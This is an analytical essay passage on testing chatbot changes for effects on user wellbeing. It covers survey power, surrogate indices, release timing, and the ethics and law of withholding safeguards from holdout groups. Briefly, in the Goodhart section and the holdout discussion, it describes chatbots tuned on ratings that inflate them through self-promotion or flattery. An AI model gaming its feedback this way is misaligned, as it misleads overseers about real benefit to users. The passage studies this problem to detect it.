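The effect in the 2018 experiment was probably significant only because of this adjustment. With its group sizes, an unadjusted difference would have had a standard error of about 0.052 SD, too large for an effect of 0.09 SD to be significant. With adjustment and ρ = 0.7, the standard error would be 0.037 SD, small enough for the effect to be significant. Adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the groups at baseline. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the people assigned to deactivate started out in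 a worse emotional state than the control group, which would have hidden part of the benefit without adjustment.

However, the adjusted design requires everyone to answer twice. If 2.4% of people answer any first survey and a share f of them return for the second, the design saves invitations only when f exceeds 1 − ρ², or 51% in this example. With 90% returning, as in the 2020 Facebook experiment, the company would need 3.7 million invitations per group instead of 6.5 million. With the 28.5% who returned in Anthropic's six-month study, it would need 11.7 million. Usage records cover everyone and need no invitation, but they help little if they barely predict wellbeing, since a correlation of 0.1 reduces the variance by only 1%.

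Testing several changes together can reduce the number of respondents needed much further. Ten changes that each add 0.01 SD add up to 0.10 SD if their effects don't overlap, and a test of all ten together needs 1,600 respondents per group, a hundredth of the number for one change alone. But the company learns only the combined effect. If five changes help by 0.02 SD each and five harm by the same amount, the effects will cancel out and the test will show no difference. Bundles make most sense when the changes share a purpose, such as making replies warmer, because the company would then keep or drop them together.

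A company can also survey only the users a change is most likely to affect. If a tenth of users account for the whole effect, an average effect of 0.01 SD across all users is 0.10 SD among that tenth, and detecting it takes 1,600 respondents per group. The company has to identify these users from traits recorded before the change, because the change may alter who looks like a heavy or lonely user.

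It is hard to predict which users will gain most from quitting. In 2020, deactivating Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD. The effect was less than half as large in every other group of users by age and sex. A new study of those women would need about 1,300 people per group to detect an effect of that size. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so chance may have inflated the estimate. They also found no clear evidence, on Facebook or Instagram, that heavy users gain most.

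### The release calendar

Consider a developer that releases a new model every two months and needs six months from each launch to read a wellbeing survey.

| Release | Launch | Survey result | Newest release by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 1 July | D |
| B | 1 March | 1 September | E |
| C | 1 May | 1 November | F |
| D | 1 July | 1 January | G |

Three more releases have launched by the time the first result arrives, including D, which launches that day. After that, the developer gets a result every two months, always about a model three releases old.

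The result on A comes too late to inform the decision to launch A, but the developer can still use it to decide whether to keep a practice that A introduced and its successors kept, such as training on thumbs ratings. If the practice lowers wellbeing, the developer can choose a better training target and drop the practice from E in September, after users have had eight months of it. To end the exposure in July, the developer would have to return users to a model from before A, if it has kept one. Measuring the practice's effect requires a comparison group whose models went without it for the full six months. If everyone moved from A to B in March, the July survey would measure a mixture of three models.

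Reading the survey sooner would save time but require more people, because slow effects are smaller at first. Sigerson and colleagues report that when social media companies change how they rank content, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If wellbeing followed the same pattern, with half of the remaining effect arriving each month, a final effect of 0.02 SD would look like this:

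| Months after launch | Effect so far | Respondents per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 SD | 157,000 |
| 2 | 0.015 SD | 70,000 |
| 3 | 0.0175 SD | 51,000 |
| 6 | 0.0197 SD | 41,000 |

A developer with enough users could reasonably check the survey results after two or three months, before most of the successors are released. This does not work if the effect changes direction, as it might if flattery feels good for weeks but later makes users lose friends.

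Testing every release would require many respondents, whatever the delay. Six comparisons a year, each able to detect 0.01 SD, would take 1.9 million respondents and about 78 million invitations. Few developers could survey their users that much, so most would have to choose one or two training practices a year to study properly.

### Predicting the slow outcome from quick ones

Instead of waiting, a developer can use a surrogate, a quickly observed outcome that predicts the slow one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into a single prediction. For a chatbot, the procedure would be:

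1. Collect records of past users that include their answers after two weeks and their wellbeing after six months. The records need not show which version each person used.
2. Fit a model that predicts six-month wellbeing from the two-week answers and from traits that the product cannot affect, such as age. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Randomly assign new users to two versions and survey them after two weeks.
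4. Calculate the index for each of them and compare the two groups' averages.

In the simplest case, the model is a weighted sum. Suppose past users' six-month wellbeing rises by 0.2 SD for each SD increase in how well they say the chatbot's advice worked out, and by 0.4 SD for each SD increase in time spent with friends. If a new version raises the first answer by 0.05 SD and the second by 0.03 SD, the predicted effect on wellbeing is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.022 SD.

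The prediction is right only if three assumptions hold. The first is that the two groups start out alike, which random assignment takes care of. The second is that past and new users with the same two-week answers and traits have the same expected slow outcome. The third, surrogacy, is the hardest to meet and requires the new version to affect the slow outcome only through the quick ones. If the version also makes people worse at deciding things alone, and this lowers their wellbeing by 0.04 SD after six months without changing their two-week answers, the true effect is −0.018 SD while the index shows a gain of 0.022 SD. The developer cannot detect this error until the slow outcome has been measured in the experiment, because the past records do not cover the new version.

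Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with a model built from three other sites. Using employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, the model came close to the true effect over nine years. The standard error fell by 35%, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants. That precision depends on the method's assumptions, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that such narrow intervals don't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

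Job training also ends, whereas a new chatbot version keeps affecting its users. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that the standard index captures only the effects of the first weeks of exposure, so it is biased if the product has further direct effects later. It proposes a version that projects the short-term outcomes forward period by period while the change stays in place. In two WeChat experiments with over a million users each, this reduced the bias by about 60% compared with simpler extrapolation methods.

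### Netflix's check on 200 tests

The largest published check of whether short tests lead to the same conclusions as longer ones measured product use, not wellbeing. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions based on 14 days of data with those based on 63 days, using 200 Netflix tests of 1,098 new versions of the company's recommendation system. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but this figure makes the method look better than it was. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time.

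Of the versions that the company would have launched using the two-week index, 79% also passed at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. But these included only 65% of all the versions that passed at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missing the rest is acceptable, because the company would need about 53% more tests to make up for them, and shorter tests could allow up to four times as many.

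Predicting long-term results from early ones would be harder for a wellbeing survey. Netflix used the early days of a daily measure to predict its average over all 63 days, and those early days made up 22% of that average. Six-month wellbeing does not include the two-week answers, and six months is nearly three times as long as 63 days.

Learning a surrogate from past experiments instead of past users avoids the common error of crediting the chatbot with happiness it didn't cause. People who chat a lot in their first weeks, for example, may be happier later because they have more free time. But Sigerson and colleagues note that a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Netflix used 123 past tests to justify a new metric, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). At six releases a year, a chatbot developer would need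 about 20 years to collect that many.

Survey noise can also make the quick and slow outcomes seem linked, even across experiments that had no effect. If the same people answer both surveys, a group that happens to contain more cheerful people will score higher on both. One remedy is to split each experiment's participants at random and estimate the quick effect from one half and the slow effect from the other. Chance differences in one half are then independent of those in the other, so a link between the two estimates should reflect the true effects.

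### When the surrogate becomes the target

A surrogate, like a delayed survey answer, may predict less well once the developer tunes the product to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days, and starts sending notifications every 7 days. Activity after 7 days goes up, but the reason it used to predict activity after 60 days no longer applies.

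The same can happen with wellbeing. Suppose each SD in a two-week rating has predicted 0.4 SD in six-month wellbeing, because good advice raised both. The developer tunes the chatbot on the rating, which rises by 0.10 SD. Of that rise, 0.04 SD comes from better advice and 0.06 SD from the chatbot reminding users how much it has helped. The surrogate predicts a wellbeing gain of 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 SD, but only the better advice has a lasting effect, so the true gain is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 SD. The difference of 0.024 SD is a new Goodhart gap, and the true ratio of the six-month gain to the two-week gain has fallen from 0.4 to 0.16. An index with several components offers only partial protection, since tuning will favor whichever component is easiest to raise for its weight.

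How often the developer must re-estimate the ratio depends on how quickly tuning lowers it. Suppose each release lowers it by 15% and the developer will accept predictions up to 25% too high. Predictions are 18% too high after one release and 38% too high after two, so an estimate is good for one further release. But on the calendar above, the newest six-month data always come from a model three releases old, which makes predictions 63% too high. Re-estimating more often would not help, because newer six-month data do not exist yet. The developer would have to go longer between releases, or tune less aggressively so that each release lowers the ratio by no more than about 7%. Using the surrogate only to reject bad versions, and never as a training reward, should also slow the decline.

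Each new estimate requires its own large survey. To measure a six-month effect of 0.02 SD with a standard error of 0.005 SD, the developer needs 80,000 respondents per group before any adjustment for earlier answers. That survey measures the slow outcome directly, so the surrogate is then useful only as an early warning for releases that don't yet have six-month results.

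## The ethics of withholding product changes

In a six-month comparison, the company keeps the holdout group on the old version of its product, usually without telling them, while everyone else gets the new one. Whether this wrongs the holdout group depends on what the company is withholding.

A holdout group that doesn't get a change of unknown value, such as a new tone of voice for a chatbot, may be missing a benefit or escaping a harm. If staff expect the change to help, as with a memory feature that did well in a short test, the group is probably losing a benefit, though usually a small one. But people who need a safeguard and don't have it can come to serious harm. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan for one such safeguard, which would pass conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model that follows safety guidelines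 more consistently.

Medical researchers justify withholding a treatment by appealing to equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that disagreement within the expert community is enough, even if individual doctors have a favorite. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* applies this idea to a trial of talking therapy for young people in Pakistan who self-harm. Its researchers asked 75 clinicians which treatment they preferred, to find out whether they were uncertain as a group.

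Before a launch, a company could poll staff and outside advisers on whether they expect the change to help. It should not assume that confident staff are right, since most of the new versions Netflix tested had no significant effect. The company can therefore defend withholding a change that its staff expect to help, but only for a limited time.

### A crisis safeguard at scale

A 0.5% holdout group for a product with 1.2 billion weekly users would contain 6 million people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applies here, withholding a crisis safeguard from the holdout group would leave 9,000 at-risk people without it every week. Over a year that is 468,000 person-weeks, though some people would be counted in more than one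 week.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimate a lot, and that it tolerates some false alarms when detecting them. Even if half of the 9,000 were false alarms, 4,500 people a week would remain.

The company estimates that its new safeguards and model cut by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. It does not give the rate for ordinary use. If we assume that the old version gives a faulty reply to 10% of at-risk users in a given week, 900 of the 9,000 would get one without the changes and 315 with them. Withholding the changes would then mean faulty replies for another 585 people a week.

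Withholding the safeguard would add almost nothing to what researchers learn from the wellbeing survey. If the safeguard raised the wellbeing of at-risk users by 0.5 SD, the average across all users would rise by only 0.00075 SD. Even with a far larger comparison group, detecting that rise would take about 14 million respondents in the holdout group, more than twice its total membership.

A company can turn this reasoning into an exemption rule by calculating

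expected serious harms = people in the holdout × weekly share at risk × weeks × added risk per at-risk person per week

and giving the change to the holdout group at once if the result exceeds a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1, or roughly a one-in-ten chance that one person comes to serious harm. A year-long holdout of 6 million exceeds it if withholding the safeguard adds a risk of more than 1 in 4.7 million per person-week. No company could show that the added risk is so low, so the crisis safeguard is exempt. A two-week test on 10,000 people would include only about 30 at-risk person-weeks and stay within the limit up to an added risk of 1 in 300. The limit is a moral judgment, and people who do not depend on the launch should set it.

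A company can exempt a safeguard from being withheld and still test it. OpenAI had its old and new models answer more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% with the old model to 91% with the new one. Such a test cannot show whether anyone is safer, because it only measures the quality of replies. Experts may also disagree about a safeguard, for instance because giving a hotline number immediately might make people stop talking. In that case, the company can randomly assign users to one of two plausible safeguards instead of giving some users none.

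### When to end a holdout

Equipoise fades as results come in. Suppose that before launch the company thinks a change is as likely to help as to harm, and that the plausible effects on wellbeing follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 SD. It then surveys new respondents every three months, and each survey finds a gain of 0.02 SD, with a standard error of 0.02 SD.

| Surveys so far | Probability that the new version is better |
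|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 8 | 99.6% |

A reasonable stopping rule is to end the holdout when the probability that either version is better reaches 95%, or on a date fixed in advance, whichever comes first. In the example, the company would give everyone the new version after the fourth survey. Waiting for the eighth would keep 6 million people on the worse version for another year, when the answer was already nearly certain. If the evidence favored the old version instead, the company would have to withdraw the change from the other 1.194 billion users, which is far more urgent. It should also recalculate the expected serious harms whenever it learns more about the old version, and end the holdout if they exceed the limit.

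More respondents can shorten the wait. A first survey with four times as many would reach 96% after three months. But that result would cover only those three months, and a chatbot that lifts people's mood early may still make them dependent later. A company that continues a holdout for this reason should say in advance which long-term question remains open. Otherwise, it could justify withholding any change indefinitely by saying that the effect might later reverse.

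### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Some people saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, others saw fewer containing negative words, and control groups had posts removed at random. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose slightly. Removing negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, and the study measured only the words people wrote, which may not reflect how they felt.

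The publication caused an outcry. Facebook had not asked anyone for specific consent, and the paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked on the study, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

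Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that experiments of this kind manipulate content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for the people involved. Instead, they observed a sample of Twitter users for a week and used a statistical model to discount other explanations. This avoids the ethical problem, but it cannot rule out every other reason why people who follow one another share a mood. According to Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, the backlash also led several companies to stop working with academics who ran experiments.

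Defenders of Facebook's experiment, which hid friends' happy posts, pointed out that its software already chose which posts people saw. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, trace the anger to what Facebook did to people rather than to its running an experiment. They say the same of OkCupid, a dating site that lied to some users about how well they matched. On this view, hiding the posts would have been just as objectionable if it had been a permanent policy for everyone. Most holdouts are easier to defend, because they keep people on a version that was acceptable to them a month earlier.

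### Releasing an untested change is also an experiment

The educational publisher Pearson randomly assigned schools to three versions of its teaching software, two of which displayed encouraging messages. The press criticized the test. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, point out that nobody had complained about the earlier software, which had no such messages, and that hardly anyone would have complained if Pearson had added them for everyone. The students without messages attempted more problems, so adding them for everyone would have been the worse choice.

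A strong argument for holdouts is that releasing a change also exposes people to unknown effects without their consent. In the example above, 6 million people keep the old version and about 1.2 billion receive a new one whose effects nobody knows. The second group includes about 1.8 million people at risk of suicide each week, and the company has asked neither group for consent. A holdout group would have been spared OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Meyer (2019) argued in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a lecture based on the paper, that organizations able to randomize often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

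However, the argument depends on equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about whether the change is better for users than no change. It does not justify withholding a safeguard or continuing a holdout after the results are clear. Users also haven't agreed to a holdout just because companies launch changes without their consent.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether people judge experiments more harshly than untested policies. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, each person rated a decision either to adopt policy A, to adopt policy B, or to run an experiment comparing the two. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated printing the checklist on badges 3.93, putting it on posters 4.35, and randomly assigning patients to one or the other 2.74. In the four studies where the researchers coded participants'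 comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy did, although the policy also affected people without mention of their consent.

Dietvorst and colleagues replied that such results can arise without any dislike of experiments. If 30% of diners cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to a random choice between a dairy dessert and a peanut one. The figures from Meyer and colleagues' non-medical scenarios fit this explanation:

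| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | Sum | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Poverty alleviation | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

The sum of the shares of people who object to each policy is the largest possible share who object to at least one. In all seven non-medical scenarios, the share who objected to the experiment exceeded that sum by at most 0.3 percentage points. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how each person would have rated the worse policy, the average was 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiments. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn also found, in six studies of their own (*Critical condition*), that people accepted corporate experiments at least as readily as the worst policy they contained.

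Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, addressed the criticism by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, so the dessert explanation cannot account for everyone. Overall, 44% ranked the experiment worst and 37% ranked it best.

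Later replications have had mixed results. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven replications with 5,200 people in total. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact repetition of an original study reproduced the aversion, while the six that changed the wording, countries or recruitment did not. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) object in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that those six changed too many things at once to tell which change mattered. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues), between 28% and 57% of clinicians and laypeople, depending on the scenario, rated a health experiment below both of the treatments it compared.

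Some people object to an experiment comparing two options even when they accept each option on its own, but how many object varies with the setting and how the experiment is described. Few of the scenarios studied resemble a chatbot holdout. A company should expect some complaints and should not hide its experiments to avoid them.

### Consent without spoiling the answers

Terms of service are weak consent to a holdout, because people accept them before the holdout exists, cannot refuse them without losing the product, and do not learn from them what the company will withhold. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms do not ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. Large companies run tens of thousands of tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025), so asking about every one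 is impractical. Long holdouts and studies of wellbeing are few enough that companies could ask.

Telling people which group they are in can distort the results. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa in which some people in the control groups thought the random division was unfair and resented it. If the holdout group's reported wellbeing fell by 0.02 SD because they learned they lacked a new feature, a feature with no effect on wellbeing would appear to raise it by 0.02 SD.

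A general notice avoids this because both groups receive the same text. *Patients’ beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses letters, brochures and posters to tell all patients that it combines care with research. A chatbot developer could similarly publish how many people it holds out, for how long, and which changes it never withholds. The notice would inform users who read it, but many would not, and it would not obtain users' agreement.

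Members of an opt-in panel agree in advance that they may wait up to six months for some changes, and they aren't told which group they are in. A panel also keeps fewer people on the old version. If half of its members answer surveys, the company needs about 157,000 people in the holdout group to detect an effect of 0.01 SD, with a much larger comparison group. At the response rates in Facebook's no-ads experiment, it would have to hold out 3.3 million. But volunteers may respond differently from other users, so the company could check the panel's results with a short random holdout.

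With later disclosure, the company waits until the holdout ends to tell people what it withheld and why, and then lets them delete their survey answers. The delay protects the measurement, but anyone who would have refused has already taken part. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that the public largely accepted trials that sought consent after random assignment, but was somewhat less comfortable with emotionally charged scenarios. The trials it described tested a common food supplement, so the result may not extend to a chatbot that people confide in.

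A right to leave the holdout group works best alongside a general notice, because people need to know they have it. Anyone who asks gets the latest version, but the analysis still counts them in their original group. If 10% of the holdout group leave at the start, a true effect of 0.020 SD shrinks to a measured 0.018 SD, and the survey needs about 23% more respondents to detect the effect as reliably. That is a modest increase, and it is worth accepting so that dissatisfied people can leave. For a holdout of several months, a company should offer at least a general notice and a right to leave. An opt-in panel is better when the study concerns mental health.

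### What the law requires

In the United States, the main regulation on human-subjects research, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Separate Food and Drug Administration rules cover privately funded trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that tests an ordinary chatbot at its own expense normally falls outside both. Maryland extends the federal standards to all human-subjects research in the state, but most states have no such law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it does not review experiments beforehand.

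Studies with university partners do not always get an ethics review. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose that no ethics board reviewed the no-ads study. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare vaccination ads. The University of Texas at Austin's board exempted the study, and the researchers did not seek consent, because they saw only aggregate figures. According to Vogt and colleagues, even when a board reviews a low-risk trial, it customarily waives consent if asking for it would make the trial impracticable.

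The European Union has no general equivalent of the Common Rule for companies. Its laws on clinical trials and medical devices could cover a chatbot sold as a treatment. Its data protection law, the GDPR, applies more widely. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must tell people why it uses the data, and will often need explicit consent for survey answers about mental health. But a person can consent to answering a survey without knowing that the company has withheld anything. The EU's AI Act provides for informed consent when developers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before launch, but these systems do not normally include general chatbots.

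For ordinary product changes, neither system sets a point at which a company must end a holdout or gives users a general right to learn afterwards that they were in one. Both generally allow a company to release such a change to everyone without a controlled test of its effect on wellbeing.

### Minors

Teenagers may agree to random assignment without understanding it. In *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents*, adolescents answered questions about hypothetical trials of HIV prevention. Only 15% worried about being used as guinea pigs, but 60% believed that the researcher would assign them to whichever group was best for their health. A chatbot developer would have to explain that users are chosen to get the change at random, regardless of what is best for each of them.

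Where the Common Rule applies, research with children generally requires a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. US privacy law requires parental consent before online services collect personal data from children under 13. Under the GDPR, when a service relies on consent, a parent must give it for children under 16, though member states can lower that age to as young as 13. These rules concern research or data, so a company can comply with the privacy rules and still withhold a feature from a teenager without asking anyone.

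Companies should leave known minors out of long holdouts and give them every safeguard immediately. Some children will still be included because they give a false age. If they made up 5% of the 6 million people in the example holdout, that would be 300,000 children. Excluding minors also means that the results apply only to adults, and a change that is harmless to adults may harm teenagers. A short study of teenagers who agree to take part and have a parent's permission could fill part of that gap.

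### Other ways to share the burden

A company can release a change to all its users in random order and use those still waiting as the comparison group. This can withhold the change for more total user time than a permanent holdout, though it seems fairer because everyone eventually gets the change. Suppose the company releases a change to 1.2 billion users in four equal waves, two weeks apart. The average wait is (0 + 2 + 4 + 6) ÷ 4 = 3 weeks, or 3.6 billion person-weeks in total. Holding out 0.5% of users for a year withholds the change for 312 million person-weeks, less than a tenth as much.

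When a change's value is unknown, the extra waiting is no real loss, because it also protects people from a change that turns out badly. But for the crisis safeguard, the extra waiting would leave at-risk people unprotected for 5.4 million person-weeks instead of 468,000. Random-order release also cannot measure effects that take longer than the rollout to appear, because no comparison group remains. Some decision-makers resist releasing changes this way. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to launch programs of uncertain effect on a large scale than to phase them in for study.

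Short holdouts limit what any one person misses. A company can shorten them further by replacing the group every three months. This works well for studying changes whose effects appear quickly, but poorly for studying dependence.

Compensation is fairest when people agree to it beforehand, as in an opt-in panel. The company has to offer both groups the same payment, because paying only the holdout group could improve its members' mood and hide a benefit of the new version. At $20 per person, paying 157,000 people in the holdout group and four times as many in the comparison group would cost $15.7 million. Payment can't make up for withholding a crisis safeguard, though it can make up for a six-month wait for a convenience.
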